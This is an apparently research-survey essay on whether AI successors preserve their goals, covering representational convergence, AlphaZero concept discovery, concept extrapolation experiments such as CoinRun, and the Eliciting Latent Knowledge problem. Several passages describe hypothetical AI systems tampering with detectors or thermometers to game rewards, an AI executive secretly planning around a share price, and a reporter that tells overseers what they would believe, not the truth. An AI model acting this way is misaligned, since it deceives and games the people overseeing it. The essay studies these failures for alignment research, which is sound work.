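Larger models can appear more alike for reasons other than shared concepts. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two such reasons. When representations have many dimensions compared with the number of test items, even unrelated ones appear similar on some measures. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 12-layer models, there are 144 chances of a good match by luck, and with two 48-layer models there are 2,304.

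To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that each photograph had the wrong caption, found the best match between layers again, and repeated this many times. If T is the real score and c is the level that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is (T − c)/(1 − c), or zero if T is below c. For example, if T were 0.16 and c were 0.02, the corrected score would be about 0.14.

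Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original experiment. Before correction, linear CKA, which compares the similarities among all the items at once, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' capability. After correction, the correlation fell to 0.45, which still accounts for about 20% of the variation in the scores, compared with 74% before. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall arrangement.

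*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that this mixed up two questions. Nearest-neighbour measures compare small groups of items and ignore exact distances, while measures such as CKA cover the whole set and depend on numerical similarities. The paper introduced a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest network of links that connects all the items, then counts the links that two models share. In the example above, both models link cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car and car to bus, so they share all four links even though they place the horse differently.

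On the same set of 204 pairs, this measure rose with capability much as the neighbour score did, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.968. Agreement was much weaker when You and colleagues also required similar distances. They gave each shared relation a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / τ)

Here d_A and d_B are the distances in the two models, each divided by a typical large distance in that model, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. At τ = 0.1, the neighbour score kept 39.2% of its original value, and at τ = 0.01 only 5.8%. The 5.8% figure makes the disagreement look larger than it is, because at that setting a 1% difference in distance removes almost two-thirds of a relation's weight. The results at looser settings would fit typical differences of roughly 10–20%. More importantly, larger models lost much of their advantage over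 smaller ones as the test became stricter. So better models agree more about which things are similar, but there is much less evidence that they agree more about how similar those things are.

### Larger datasets and newer models

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models drops as the dataset grows. Among 1,024 items, a photograph of a dog may have cats and horses as near neighbours, but among millions, the nearest neighbours could all be dogs, and the models would have to agree about which dogs are most alike. Agreement on broad categories approaches the level found between two models of the same kind, but agreement on the ordering within a category falls short of it. Longer captions increase agreement, though the improvement levels off before the gap closes.

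The paper also finds that for recent language models, agreement with vision models stops rising as scores on reasoning benchmarks improve. However, *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the original trend continues in newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. These results may be compatible, since a model can get better at reasoning without learning anything new about how things look. Herbst and colleagues also find that separately trained vision and language models can agree more than models explicitly trained to match images with text, though they still agree much less than pairs of models that work with the same kind of data.

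For many instructions, it would be enough for AI systems to converge on broad categories. But goals tend to fail on finer distinctions, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon or whether someone at the end of a corridor is blocking a vent, and measured agreement between systems is weakest on these distinctions.

### Translating between representations

If two models arrange concepts similarly, it should be possible to translate one model's representations into the other's without examples of the same input represented by both. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, which search systems use to compare documents. Their method learns from the two models' embeddings of different texts. It converts each embedding into a shared intermediate form and then into the other model's form. The translated embeddings were close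 to those the other model would have produced, even when the models had different architectures, sizes and training datasets. They preserved enough information for an attacker with only the embeddings to infer sensitive facts about the original documents.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to translate a goal, because de Blanc's search for a map between two world models could handle only tiny models. However, the new method translates representations of texts similar to those it was trained on. A successor would need to translate a goal for situations that its predecessor had never represented.

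Researchers have also found individual features that different networks share. Huh and colleagues describe "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models, and an experiment in which the first part of a text model trained in English worked with the last part of one trained in French. Such examples may make networks' features seem more orderly than they are, since researchers notice familiar features more easily than strange ones. One vision model, for instance, had a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Edge detectors are also close to the best solution for any system that must process images efficiently, so finding them in many networks is little evidence of whether networks would share a concept such as harm.

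Developers usually can't swap parts directly between models, even ones with a similar structure. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), separate training gives the models incompatible coordinates, much as two maps of a city can agree on the streets but use different grids. If developers copied the numbers that encode a goal from one model into another, those numbers could represent something unrelated in the second model.

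Successors that share a starting point may be easier to handle. The same paper describes experiments that made two copies of a partly trained network and continued training them on the same data in different orders. If the copies were made late enough, the networks stayed close enough that blending their parameters still gave a network with low error. ResNet-50, an image classifier, needed about 20% of its training before this worked. Unlike a successor built from scratch, one that develops from its predecessor through further training might therefore keep many of its predecessor's coordinates, at least if the new data resembles the old.

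### Similarity to people

Two models can become more similar to each other without becoming more similar to people. The evidence Huh and colleagues discuss on whether models resemble people is mostly encouraging. Language models trained only on text represent the relations between colours much as people see them, and larger models match human vision more closely. Researchers have also found similarities between activity in neural networks and in brains, although these depend heavily on the training data.

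*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from the hypothesis that if brains and models approach the same picture of reality, larger models and models trained on more varied tasks should match brain activity better. Finding this pattern among the models tested so far would fit the prediction, but would not show that the trend continues once models surpass human ability.

There are reasons to expect models' similarity to human judgements to level off. People don't fully agree with one another about which things are similar, so a model can match human judgements only up to a point. Huh and colleagues also suggest that when one representation contains less information than another, the missing information limits how well they can match. A system that distinguished a thousand kinds of distress might still agree with people about the few kinds they can recognise, even if most of its distinctions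 had no human counterpart. A score based only on human judgements would then stay flat as the system's ontology grew, and would not reveal the change. Present evidence does not settle whether this similarity keeps rising or where it would stop.

### Concepts from a superhuman chess player

DeepMind's AlphaZero is far better at chess than people, and it learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the network's internal activity.

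Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then searched for a direction v in its internal representation that was more active along the preferred line:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

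Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activity at the same point along the better and worse lines. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, favours a concept that depends on few of the network's units.

The researchers kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because positions from AlphaZero's games did not consistently describe those concepts better than positions from human games did, leaving fewer than one in fifty of the original candidates. In one late layer of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while an equal number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. This difference suggests that some of AlphaZero's concepts don't arise in human play.

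Four leading grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts. Each player tried four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried four new puzzles for the same concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
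| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

(The journal prints the last score as 7 of 15, but the improvement of 6 percentage points beside it fits 7 of 16, as do the percentages in the 2023 preprint.)

Overall, the players went from 25% correct to 46%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, for which Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That seems too small, because the usual calculation can't give less than about 0.3 for eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles. The average gain would still probably be more than chance, but it is less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

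The study had no control group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the new puzzles may have been easier or harder than the first set. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves, and they call the study a proof of concept. Its filters favoured concepts that were easy to teach, at least to another network, so the results can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn.

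In one puzzle, a grandmaster mistakenly wanted to move a bishop straight to a particular square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke a pawn to advance, then retreated it to that square. The advanced pawn later made a queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster understood the idea after seeing the solution. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a concept that another player failed to learn, in which AlphaZero gave more weight to space and active pieces than to extra material and king safety. Chess players know all of these ideas, but AlphaZero prioritized them differently.

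This is a warning for goal translation, because a successor could share every concept in an instruction and still weight them very differently. Chess also leaves out the hardest part of the problem. AlphaZero and people play with the same board, rules and objective, and checkmate stays defined however much AlphaZero learns.

### Shared data or a shared world

Large models may form similar concepts because developers train them on overlapping collections of human-made text and images from the internet. A photographer who takes a picture of a dog and an editor who captions it "a dog" have agreed on a category before any model trains on the picture.

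*Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) explores how overlap between datasets affects the similarity of models' representations. It also notes earlier evidence that models trained on separate sets of face images develop similar representations. Shared images can't explain that result, but both sets were photographs that people had taken of faces.

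Similar architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models scored 0.864 on CKA before training and 0.612 afterwards, so training made them less alike by this measure. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and shared data. CKA can give high scores to unrelated representations, which may partly explain the score before training but would not alone explain the fall. The effect also depends on the measure. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared how representations change from one input to another and found almost no similarity between untrained models. It also found shared structure between a model trained on a standard image collection and one trained on images and text from the web, but it leaves open how to separate the effects of shared data from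 those of shared world structure.

AlphaZero is the best evidence against a pure shared-data explanation, because it developed human chess concepts without human games. However, the rules of chess fully define the environment, and they are the same for people and AlphaZero. The result suggests that a shared environment and aim can produce shared concepts, but it doesn't establish that they would do so in the physical world, where agents can observe different things and want different outcomes.

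A better test would train one group of models on human text and photographs, and another on measurements that no person had selected or labelled, such as continuous recordings from randomly placed sensors. Both groups would predict some of the same events, and researchers would vary the architecture separately from the data. If convergence comes from the world, agreement about those events should grow as both groups improve, even without shared data. If convergence comes from human data, agreement should be much weaker between the groups than within them, and should rise when researchers add human data to the second group. This test would not fully answer the objection from physics, since people would still have designed the sensors.

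*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similar internal structure doesn't establish what either model represents. Suppose two networks both respond to dogs and, on dark nights, to foxes. They might both represent dogs and make mistakes at night, or both represent "dog or fox in the dark" and make no mistakes. Their agreement doesn't show which is true. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task, which would also reveal more about its goals.

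### From shared concepts to shared goals

Similarity scores average over many items, so two models can score high and still disagree about an important one. The two models in the example score 0.8, but one groups the horse with animals and the other with vehicles. If someone told the first model to keep vehicles out of a park, it would let horses in, but a successor that adopted the second model's grouping would keep them out.

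Two AI systems could agree on every item and still have different goals. For example, a system that pursues comfortable rooms and one that pursues thermometer readings could have identical representations. To learn which goal a system has, researchers have to test what it does when the two goals conflict, or find the part of the network that determines its choices and work out what that part responds to.

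These experiments also mostly compare separately developed models, while deferral depends on how a system relates to the successor it builds. Developers could measure this by scoring how closely each new generation matches its predecessor on the concepts used in its instructions. A sudden drop in the score would be a reason to check those concepts before handing over more work. A steady score would be weaker evidence that the concepts had stayed the same, because the successor's ontology might have changed in cases the test didn't cover.

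Most of the models tested so far are also well below superhuman ability. The 204 pairs in the two re-analyses use language models from families current in 2023, and even the newer models in later studies learned mainly from human data. The results therefore provide little evidence about a system trained mostly on its own discoveries.

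## Extending human concepts to cases people have not considered

Similarity scores compare how two AI systems treat inputs that researchers chose to test. A successor will also face cases that nobody tested, including some that nobody has thought of. What its goal requires in those cases depends on how it extends concepts that people learned from familiar examples.

Stuart Armstrong, whose 2011 typology ranked the ways a goal translation could fail, later worked on this problem with Rebecca Gorman. By 2022, when he discussed it in the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he was working on it at the company Aligned AI.

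Armstrong and Gorman call it model splintering when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another. If this leaves a goal, reward or preference without a valid meaning, they call it value splintering. Concept extrapolation is their term for extending a concept from one world model to another, and value extrapolation is their term for doing so with a goal or preference. De Blanc's ontological crisis is an extreme form of value splintering, but splintering can also be partial, and it doesn't require new physics.

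Suppose an AI's reward depends on lowering the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere, as measured by detectors across the Earth's surface. A lower reading means cleaner air as long as nobody interferes with the detectors, but an AI that tampers with them breaks this connection. You could then say that the concept of "measured concentration" has broken down, or that it is intact but no longer correlates with the actual concentration. Armstrong and Gorman accept both descriptions, because most of the labels people use refer to collections of features that usually occur together.

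### A repainted car and a human being

Software controlling a car park's barrier might learn to recognise a resident's car from a year of photographs, all showing a red car with a dent in one door and the same number plate. The photographs fit "the red car with the dent", "this particular vehicle" and "whatever carries this plate" equally well. If the resident then paints the car blue, the first description no longer fits it, but the other two still do.

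People have no trouble with this case. It is still her car, because the barrier is there to let in people who have paid, and the paint doesn't affect whether she has. But a police officer looking for a red car that left the scene of a crime would care about the colour. Even in this simple case, the right way to extend the concept depends on what someone wants it for.

"Human being" is much harder. Philosophers have not found a definition that works in every circumstance, and nobody can write one in terms of quantum fields. Armstrong suggests instead giving an AI all living people as examples, along with some borderline cases such as apes, which are not human but are closer to being human than ants are. The AI would then extend the concept to new circumstances, ideally better than people could.

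A description in terms of fields would distinguish many things that the examples never separated. It might treat a person as a pattern, as a continuous process, or as a pattern in a particular kind of matter. All living people fit all three descriptions. But if someone took a body apart and rebuilt it from other atoms, the result would be the same person under some of these descriptions and not under others, and people have no shared purpose, like parking, that the AI could use to choose between them.

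Armstrong has also described an intermediate case, in which an AI chief executive, trained to raise its company's share price, starts making semi-sentient teddy bears that contain cloned human brain tissue. The government bans the bears and the company closes. As the AI had planned from the start, the shareholders, who own the only prototypes, gain prestige and very attentive assistants.

Two concepts have splintered here. The share price no longer measures what the shareholders gained, but an accountant could at least try to compare the value of the bears with that of the lost shares. Whether anyone should make such bears is a new moral question for most people, and their answers may depend on whether they think first of pets, servants or medical research. Armstrong argues that people can still reach sensible conclusions about such things. For example, they rarely decide that they should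 raise a share price by hacking the display that shows it.

### Listing the possible meanings

Training cases may fit several concepts. In the method that Armstrong and others propose, the system lists some of these concepts, then searches new, unlabelled cases for ones where the concepts give different answers. It needs information that the training cases don't contain to choose between them. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee et al. call the stage of finding concepts that disagree "diversify" and the stage of choosing between them "disambiguate".

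For example, developers trained a classifier to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. It seemed to do well until someone found that it was detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. To avoid this mistake, a system using the new method would produce one detector for collapsed lungs and another for drains, find X-rays on which they disagree, and ask its programmers which one they wanted.

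Asking can require a lot of answers or very few. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) gives a formula for how many randomly chosen cases people must label to find the best of N candidates:

m = 2(log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

Here δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong candidate, and Δ is the difference in error rate between the best candidate and the next best. With two candidates, a 5% chance of a mistake and a difference of one half, 36 labels are enough. With a thousand candidates, 85 are enough. But if the difference is only one tenth, choosing between two candidates takes 877 labels.

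When people label randomly chosen cases, considering many candidate ways to extend a concept requires few extra labels, but telling apart candidates that rarely disagree requires many. A system that has already found where its candidates disagree can get by with far fewer labels by asking a person about one of those cases. If one candidate is exactly right and the person understands the question, a single answer settles the disagreement.

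The system could also act conservatively by trying to do well under every candidate, but this is difficult. Suppose an AI learned from videos of happy people and can't tell whether to make people happy (R₁) or to make more such videos (R₂). It has 100 units of resources. Making one person happy takes 10 units and making a video takes 1. If it maximises the average of the two scores, it uses all its resources to make 100 videos and makes no one happy.

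Armstrong suggests maximising log(R₁) + log(R₂) instead. A score of zero on either goal would then be infinitely bad, so the AI divides its resources equally and produces five happy people and 50 videos. This avoids the worst outcome but wastes half the resources. With ten candidate goals, the AI would spend nine tenths of its resources on things nobody had asked for. The mixture also works badly if pursuing one goal harms the other, for instance if the easiest way to film smiles is to drug people.

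Sometimes people may not want any single candidate. Armstrong, for example, doubts there is an unambiguous way to extend "liberty", and people might prefer to combine several meanings and revise them as they learn more. None of these ways of deciding helps if the candidates don't include the intended concept, so most of the experiments have concentrated on producing a good list of candidates.

### Faces, words and a misplaced coin

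Aligned AI built an early benchmark, HappyFaces, from photographs of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled photographs, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. An unlabelled set contains all four combinations. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words, without being told that these are the two features.

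The mix rate is the proportion of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict. At a mix rate of 10%, the company's own method scored 0.925. Two classifiers that both read the word would score 0.75 on a balanced test set, because they would get every word and half of the expressions right. The method therefore covered 70% of the distance between 0.75 and a perfect score.

One critic pointed out that an algorithm could do this task without reasoning about goals. It could sort the unlabelled images into four clusters, identify which two also appear in the labelled set, and build both classifiers from that. This fairly describes what the benchmark measures. An algorithm that passes it can find a division already visible in the new data, but may be no better at extending a concept to something truly unfamiliar.

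*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) moved from pictures to an agent that acts. In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids monsters and lava, and is rewarded for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. The researchers trained a standard agent for 200 million steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent tended to run past the coin. In one level it kept jumping against the far wall with the coin in view behind it.

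Their own agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It explored 50 of the new levels without reward and produced two candidate goals, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the other version, a person looked at two images, one that scored highly under each goal, and picked the one that showed success. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen goal.

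| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% |
| ACE with one human answer | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as more than a fourfold improvement, because ACE beat the random agent by 16.2 percentage points and the standard agent beat it by only 3.6. Compared directly with the standard agent, ACE got the coin in about 13 more levels per hundred. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the paper gives no score for an agent that received the true reward there, so it is hard to tell whether ACE failed because it had a poor grasp of the goal or because it played clumsily. ACE also had some practice in the new levels, equal to only 0.05% of the original training, while the standard agent had none.

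Fortune (2023) reported that ACE tests which of its two hypotheses best explains the new data. In the published experiment, a person had to make that choice, because levels without rewards contain no evidence about which goal the designers meant. Armstrong and colleagues left automating this choice to later papers.

### What later tests found

The 2023 algorithm was proprietary, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a method of the same name in enough detail to show how the list of candidates is produced. The method trains several classifiers together, all of which must fit the labelled cases. It also looks for unlabelled cases on which the classifiers already lean in different directions, and trains the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those cases.

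Suppose classifier A gives a 60% chance that a face is happy and classifier B gives 30%. The chance that A would call it happy and B would not is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, while the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. ACE computes both probabilities for every unlabelled image and picks the images with the highest values for each. If the user expects the two concepts to disagree on at least 10% of 1,000 images, it picks 50 of each kind. It then trains the classifiers on these images and repeats the process, so a small accidental difference between two classifiers can grow into a difference between two concepts.

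Daniels and colleagues tested this on six sets of images and text, with five mix rates and three training runs for each configuration. They compared it with Lee et al.'s method, which pushes the classifiers towards statistical independence, and with D-BAT, which pushes them to disagree as much as possible. Each method did best when its assumption about the data was true. Independence worked best at a mix rate of 50% and maximal disagreement at 100%. ACE did best at 10% with a lower bound of 10%, and at 50% or more with a bound of 50%, but the 50% version did poorly at lower mix rates.

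This is progress, because the user of ACE has to guess only a lower bound, and Daniels and colleagues also describe ways to estimate the mix rate without labels. But they used the correct test labels to decide which classifier matched which concept, so the comparison measures how well the methods list candidates, not how well anyone could choose between them. The researchers also picked two clear human concepts for each dataset in advance. Two concepts can disagree in only two ways, but ten can disagree in 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022, and after a change of ontology nobody would know how many concepts to look for.

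ACE also relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis. It places its classifiers' boundaries where there are few cases, on the assumption that human concepts have their boundaries there too. This assumption fits concepts like "dog" and "tree" better than consent or the difference between a minor and an adult, where people have drawn the boundary among many similar cases.

Other research has found that methods of this type are sensitive to the designer's choices. In standard image tests, using the second-best choice instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and producing more candidates didn't fix the problem. Developers also can't assume that a generally better system will extend its concepts better. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) notes that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have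 higher average accuracy on new data too, but it identifies coherent groups of new cases within those averages for which this pattern does not hold. A successor could therefore have an excellent overall record and still be worse than its predecessor on one kind of case.

### A reporter for things people cannot see

In all these tests, people could look at a disputed case and give the right answer. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what to do when people can't. They described an AI that protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave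 a picture of it in front of the camera.

The predictor must in some sense contain this information, because it needs it to forecast what the camera would show. The researchers want to add a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train the reporter on simple cases where people know the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

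Two different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the world into human terms. Suppose people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad, while the predictor represents what is at every point in space. The translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which human description covers it. A human simulator reports what a person would believe after watching the video. In the easy cases, what people believe is true, so the two reporters give the same answers. If the diamond has been stolen and the camera is showing a picture of it, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is safe.

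Christiano and colleagues don't claim to know whether training would produce the simulator or the translator. But if people make labelling mistakes, training will favour the simulator. Suppose they label 10,000 cases and get 1% wrong because something on the video misled them. A perfect simulator matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator, which reports the truth, matches only 9,900.

Researchers have looked for training penalties that would favour the translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator needs only the information in the video. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers would then vary as much as the reward required without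 showing what had happened to the diamond.

The group rejects any training strategy for which someone can describe a plausible failure, however unlikely that failure is in practice, so a strategy rejected because of these counterexamples might still work on real systems. Daniels and colleagues later tried ACE on a related task, in which a system has to detect tampering with its measurements. ACE performed competitively without using the untrusted measurements, and they call this result an early positive sign.

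*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. When a delegate checks its successor, the successor is the report's "predictor", and the delegate trains a "reporter" to answer questions about what the predictor knows. The delegate must check whether the successor's plans keep people safe, in the delegate's sense of "safe", but it can train the reporter only on cases it can judge itself. If the reporter learns to simulate the delegate's own judgment instead, the delegate's mistaken beliefs will appear to be confirmed by a more capable system.

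### Retraining a reporter on its own answers

Christiano and colleagues limited their problem to questions with clear answers. Researchers responding to their report argued that this limit might not hold, because a reporter good enough to be useful would also have to answer questions that depend on human values.

The argument starts with a set of easy cases, E, which people can judge perfectly. The reporters that an automatic method produces must be both conservative and helpful. A conservative reporter never answers yes when the true answer is no, although it may answer no when the true answer is yes. A helpful reporter answers yes in at least one case outside E, and because the reporter is also conservative, that answer is correct.

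People can therefore add the new case to the training set and run the method again on the larger set, E′. The next reporter settles at least one case outside E′, and the process repeats. A combined reporter that outputs yes whenever any of these reporters does is still conservative, because none of them outputs yes wrongly. If the method can always take another step while unsettled cases remain, it stops only when none are left. People would then have gone from a limited number of easy examples to a system that answers the question correctly in every possible case.

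The researchers find no contradiction in this, but they don't believe it. In some of those cases people would have to adjust a concept, and they do that according to what they care about. The easy examples contained only factual questions with objective answers, so the researchers ask where the information about human values would have come from.

Their best example is surgery on a pet dog. Suppose a plan would turn the dog's whole body into its mirror image. Every organ would work, and the answer to "Is the dog healthy?" might well be yes. But many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and a mirror-image dog could not digest any food on Earth. It would starve within days, and an owner who didn't know about this property of molecules would find nothing wrong with its body.

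Now suppose the plan mirrors the diamond in the vault instead. Nobody would mind, and everyone would agree the diamond was still there. Moving or turning either object is also harmless. A reporter trained only on ordinary dogs and diamonds must treat mirroring, a simple geometric change, as important for dogs but not for diamonds. The researchers think this would require knowledge of what people value about each.

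An obvious objection is that retraining a reporter on its own answers creates no information, so any information in the final reporter must already have been in the examples, the predictors, or the assumptions. One reader thought the information came from assuming that every case has a true answer and that the method can always extend its knowledge safely. The researchers replied that anyone who finds the conclusion unbelievable must reject one of these assumptions, and that it is hard to reject any of them and still believe in automatic methods of this kind.

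But the assumption of endless progress is very strong. It requires a correct next step from every set of settled cases, even when the only cases left depend on human values. Someone who doubts that a method could handle those cases has no reason to accept the assumption. On this reading, the argument is a good reason to distrust any guarantee without a stated limit, but a weaker reason to think that limited methods will fail.

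The process may also never reach its end point, even if each step succeeds. If E covers 10% of cases and successive rounds add 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, the total never passes 20%. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that the process gets there. They also suspect that the argument would work with a much weaker safety guarantee, but errors would then accumulate. If each round had an independent 1% chance of adding a wrong yes, the chance of a hundred rounds without one would be about 37%.

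Another objection is that a reporter can leave unclear cases open. It could answer "ambiguous" when someone takes the diamond apart and reassembles it, and the AI could choose a plan that leaves the diamond alone. People can want a future in which nobody is burning in a volcano without settling what counts as a person in every arrangement of matter. The researchers answer that identifying the cases to leave open already requires knowledge of human values. People most need to adjust a concept when it no longer serves their purposes, so a system can identify those cases only if it has information about those purposes.

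This reply seems too strong for ordinary use. A reporter could give no answer whenever a plan involves a physical change that its examples didn't contain. It would not judge either the mirrored dog or the mirrored diamond, and would lose only a few useful answers about diamonds. The rule needs no theory of what dogs are for. But it fails for a successor with a new ontology, because every case would then differ from the examples in ways they didn't cover. A reporter that followed the rule strictly would never answer, and one that relaxed it would need a way to tell which differences matter.

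The researchers call their work early and admit they have no formal proof of impossibility. They add that even with such a proof, people could still work out what is inside a successor's world model piece by piece. The proof would rule out only doing this automatically and with a guarantee, from a limited set of easy cases.

### Where the missing information could come from

The argument about the dog assumes a system that has learned only from factual examples. The leading language models were trained on a lot of text about dogs and their owners. A model that could work out the chemistry could also predict that the dog would starve and that its owner would object. So current systems may already contain much of the information the researchers found missing, though it comes from general training rather than from the examples that defined the concept.

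A more hopeful argument is that any AI able to do science can handle splintered goals. In CoinRun, it would notice that its past rewards fit both "get the coin" and "go to the right", and look for an experiment to decide between them. An AI that couldn't do this would be too poor a scientist to improve itself, and so less dangerous. The argument is convincing that a capable AI would notice the ambiguity. But no experiment inside the new CoinRun levels could have settled which goal the designers meant. The agent could only find out by asking them, and an agent already pursuing the right-hand end has no particular reason to ask.

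By 2026, Armstrong was seeking support for a research programme on the same difference between facts and values. An AI can drop a concept that stops being useful for prediction. For example, it might predict the world well by modelling atoms, without any concept of a human. But if its goal is to protect humans, it has to replace "human" in the goal with something else, and no observation will show whether it has chosen well. Armstrong therefore expects AI systems to improve more at prediction than at extending values, unless developers build that ability in directly.

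Armstrong gives a small example. According to an old story, Plato defined man as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. Armstrong described the scene to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without mentioning a chicken, saying that Diogenes was gripping a small, pale fellow by the neck and arguing that the fellow was too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. It recognised the similarity to the story and suggested using a chicken instead, but didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken.

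This was one informal trial, and the description was misleading. One reader also objected that a model given a few words has far less information than a person who can see the bird. But a delegate would often be in the model's position, because it would learn about a successor's plans through descriptions the successor wrote in its own terms. The delegate would have to notice when a description left out what people would care about most.

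Anyone who leaves goal translation to successors must get the missing information from more human judgement or from values the successor already has. Human judgement is the safer source while it is available. If a delegate lists several readings of its goal and asks humans when those readings conflict, a mistranslation no longer looks right by default. In the toy model of compounding error, each generation could then find and remove more of the error it inherits.

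People can judge only a limited number of cases, though. If a delegate met ten unclear cases in what would be a day's work for a person, then at the speed Redwood Research expects, each copy would send people at least 300 questions a day. Many of the questions would also be hard to ask. An image classifier can show someone two pictures, but an advanced AI may have no picture that shows the difference between two abstract concepts in its world model. It would have to use its own intelligence to explain the choice, and people would depend on it wanting to do so fairly.

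If a successor already shares people's values, it can decide for them how their concepts apply to new cases. The researchers who made the iteration argument accept this, and give a human mind running on a computer as an example. Such a mind could learn a new physics, decide what "diamond" should mean in it, and tell ordinary people whether their diamond was safe. People could reasonably trust the answer because the mind would be extending the concept for the same purposes as theirs. Supporters of deferral need their first delegate to resemble that mind closely enough. Under partial delegation, people can check the resemblance by answering some of the delegate's questions themselves and comparing the results. Under full delegation they stop checking, and the delegate has to use the values it already has to settle whatever the training cases left open.

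## Experiments on whether goals change as models gain capability

Developers will keep training a successor to make it more useful, and that training could unintentionally change what its goal refers to. A neural network's goal, so far as it has one, depends on features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent things such as the temperature of a room. Learning to predict or act better can reorganise those features. The reward will then correct the goal only when the old and new features lead to different actions, and ordinary tasks may contain few such cases.

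### A fixed read-out of a moving feature

Suppose part of a network gives each plan a score of w·h, where h is the network activity the plan produces and w is a direction in the space of that activity. At first, w points exactly along the direction that represents how much a plan improves a room's comfort, C. A second direction, at right angles to the first, represents how much the plan improves the thermometer reading, T, so the score is C alone.

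Now suppose further training turns both features by 60 degrees while w stays where it was. The read-out keeps cos 60° = 0.50 of the intended quantity and picks up sin 60° = 0.87 of the other:

score = 0.50·C + 0.87·T

(If the features rotate in the opposite direction, the second term is negative.) A plan that makes the room more comfortable without affecting the thermometer scores 0.50, and a plan that changes only the reading scores 0.87, so the system will choose to tamper with the thermometer. But while the thermometer works, C and T are equal and the score ranks every plan as it did before, so ordinary tasks wouldn't reveal the change.

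The natural reply, that training adjusts the read-out along with the features, is a good one when the training includes cases that separate C from T. If C and T vary independently and by similar amounts, the turned read-out's average squared error is as large as if it gave every plan the average score. Training would quickly reduce an error that large.

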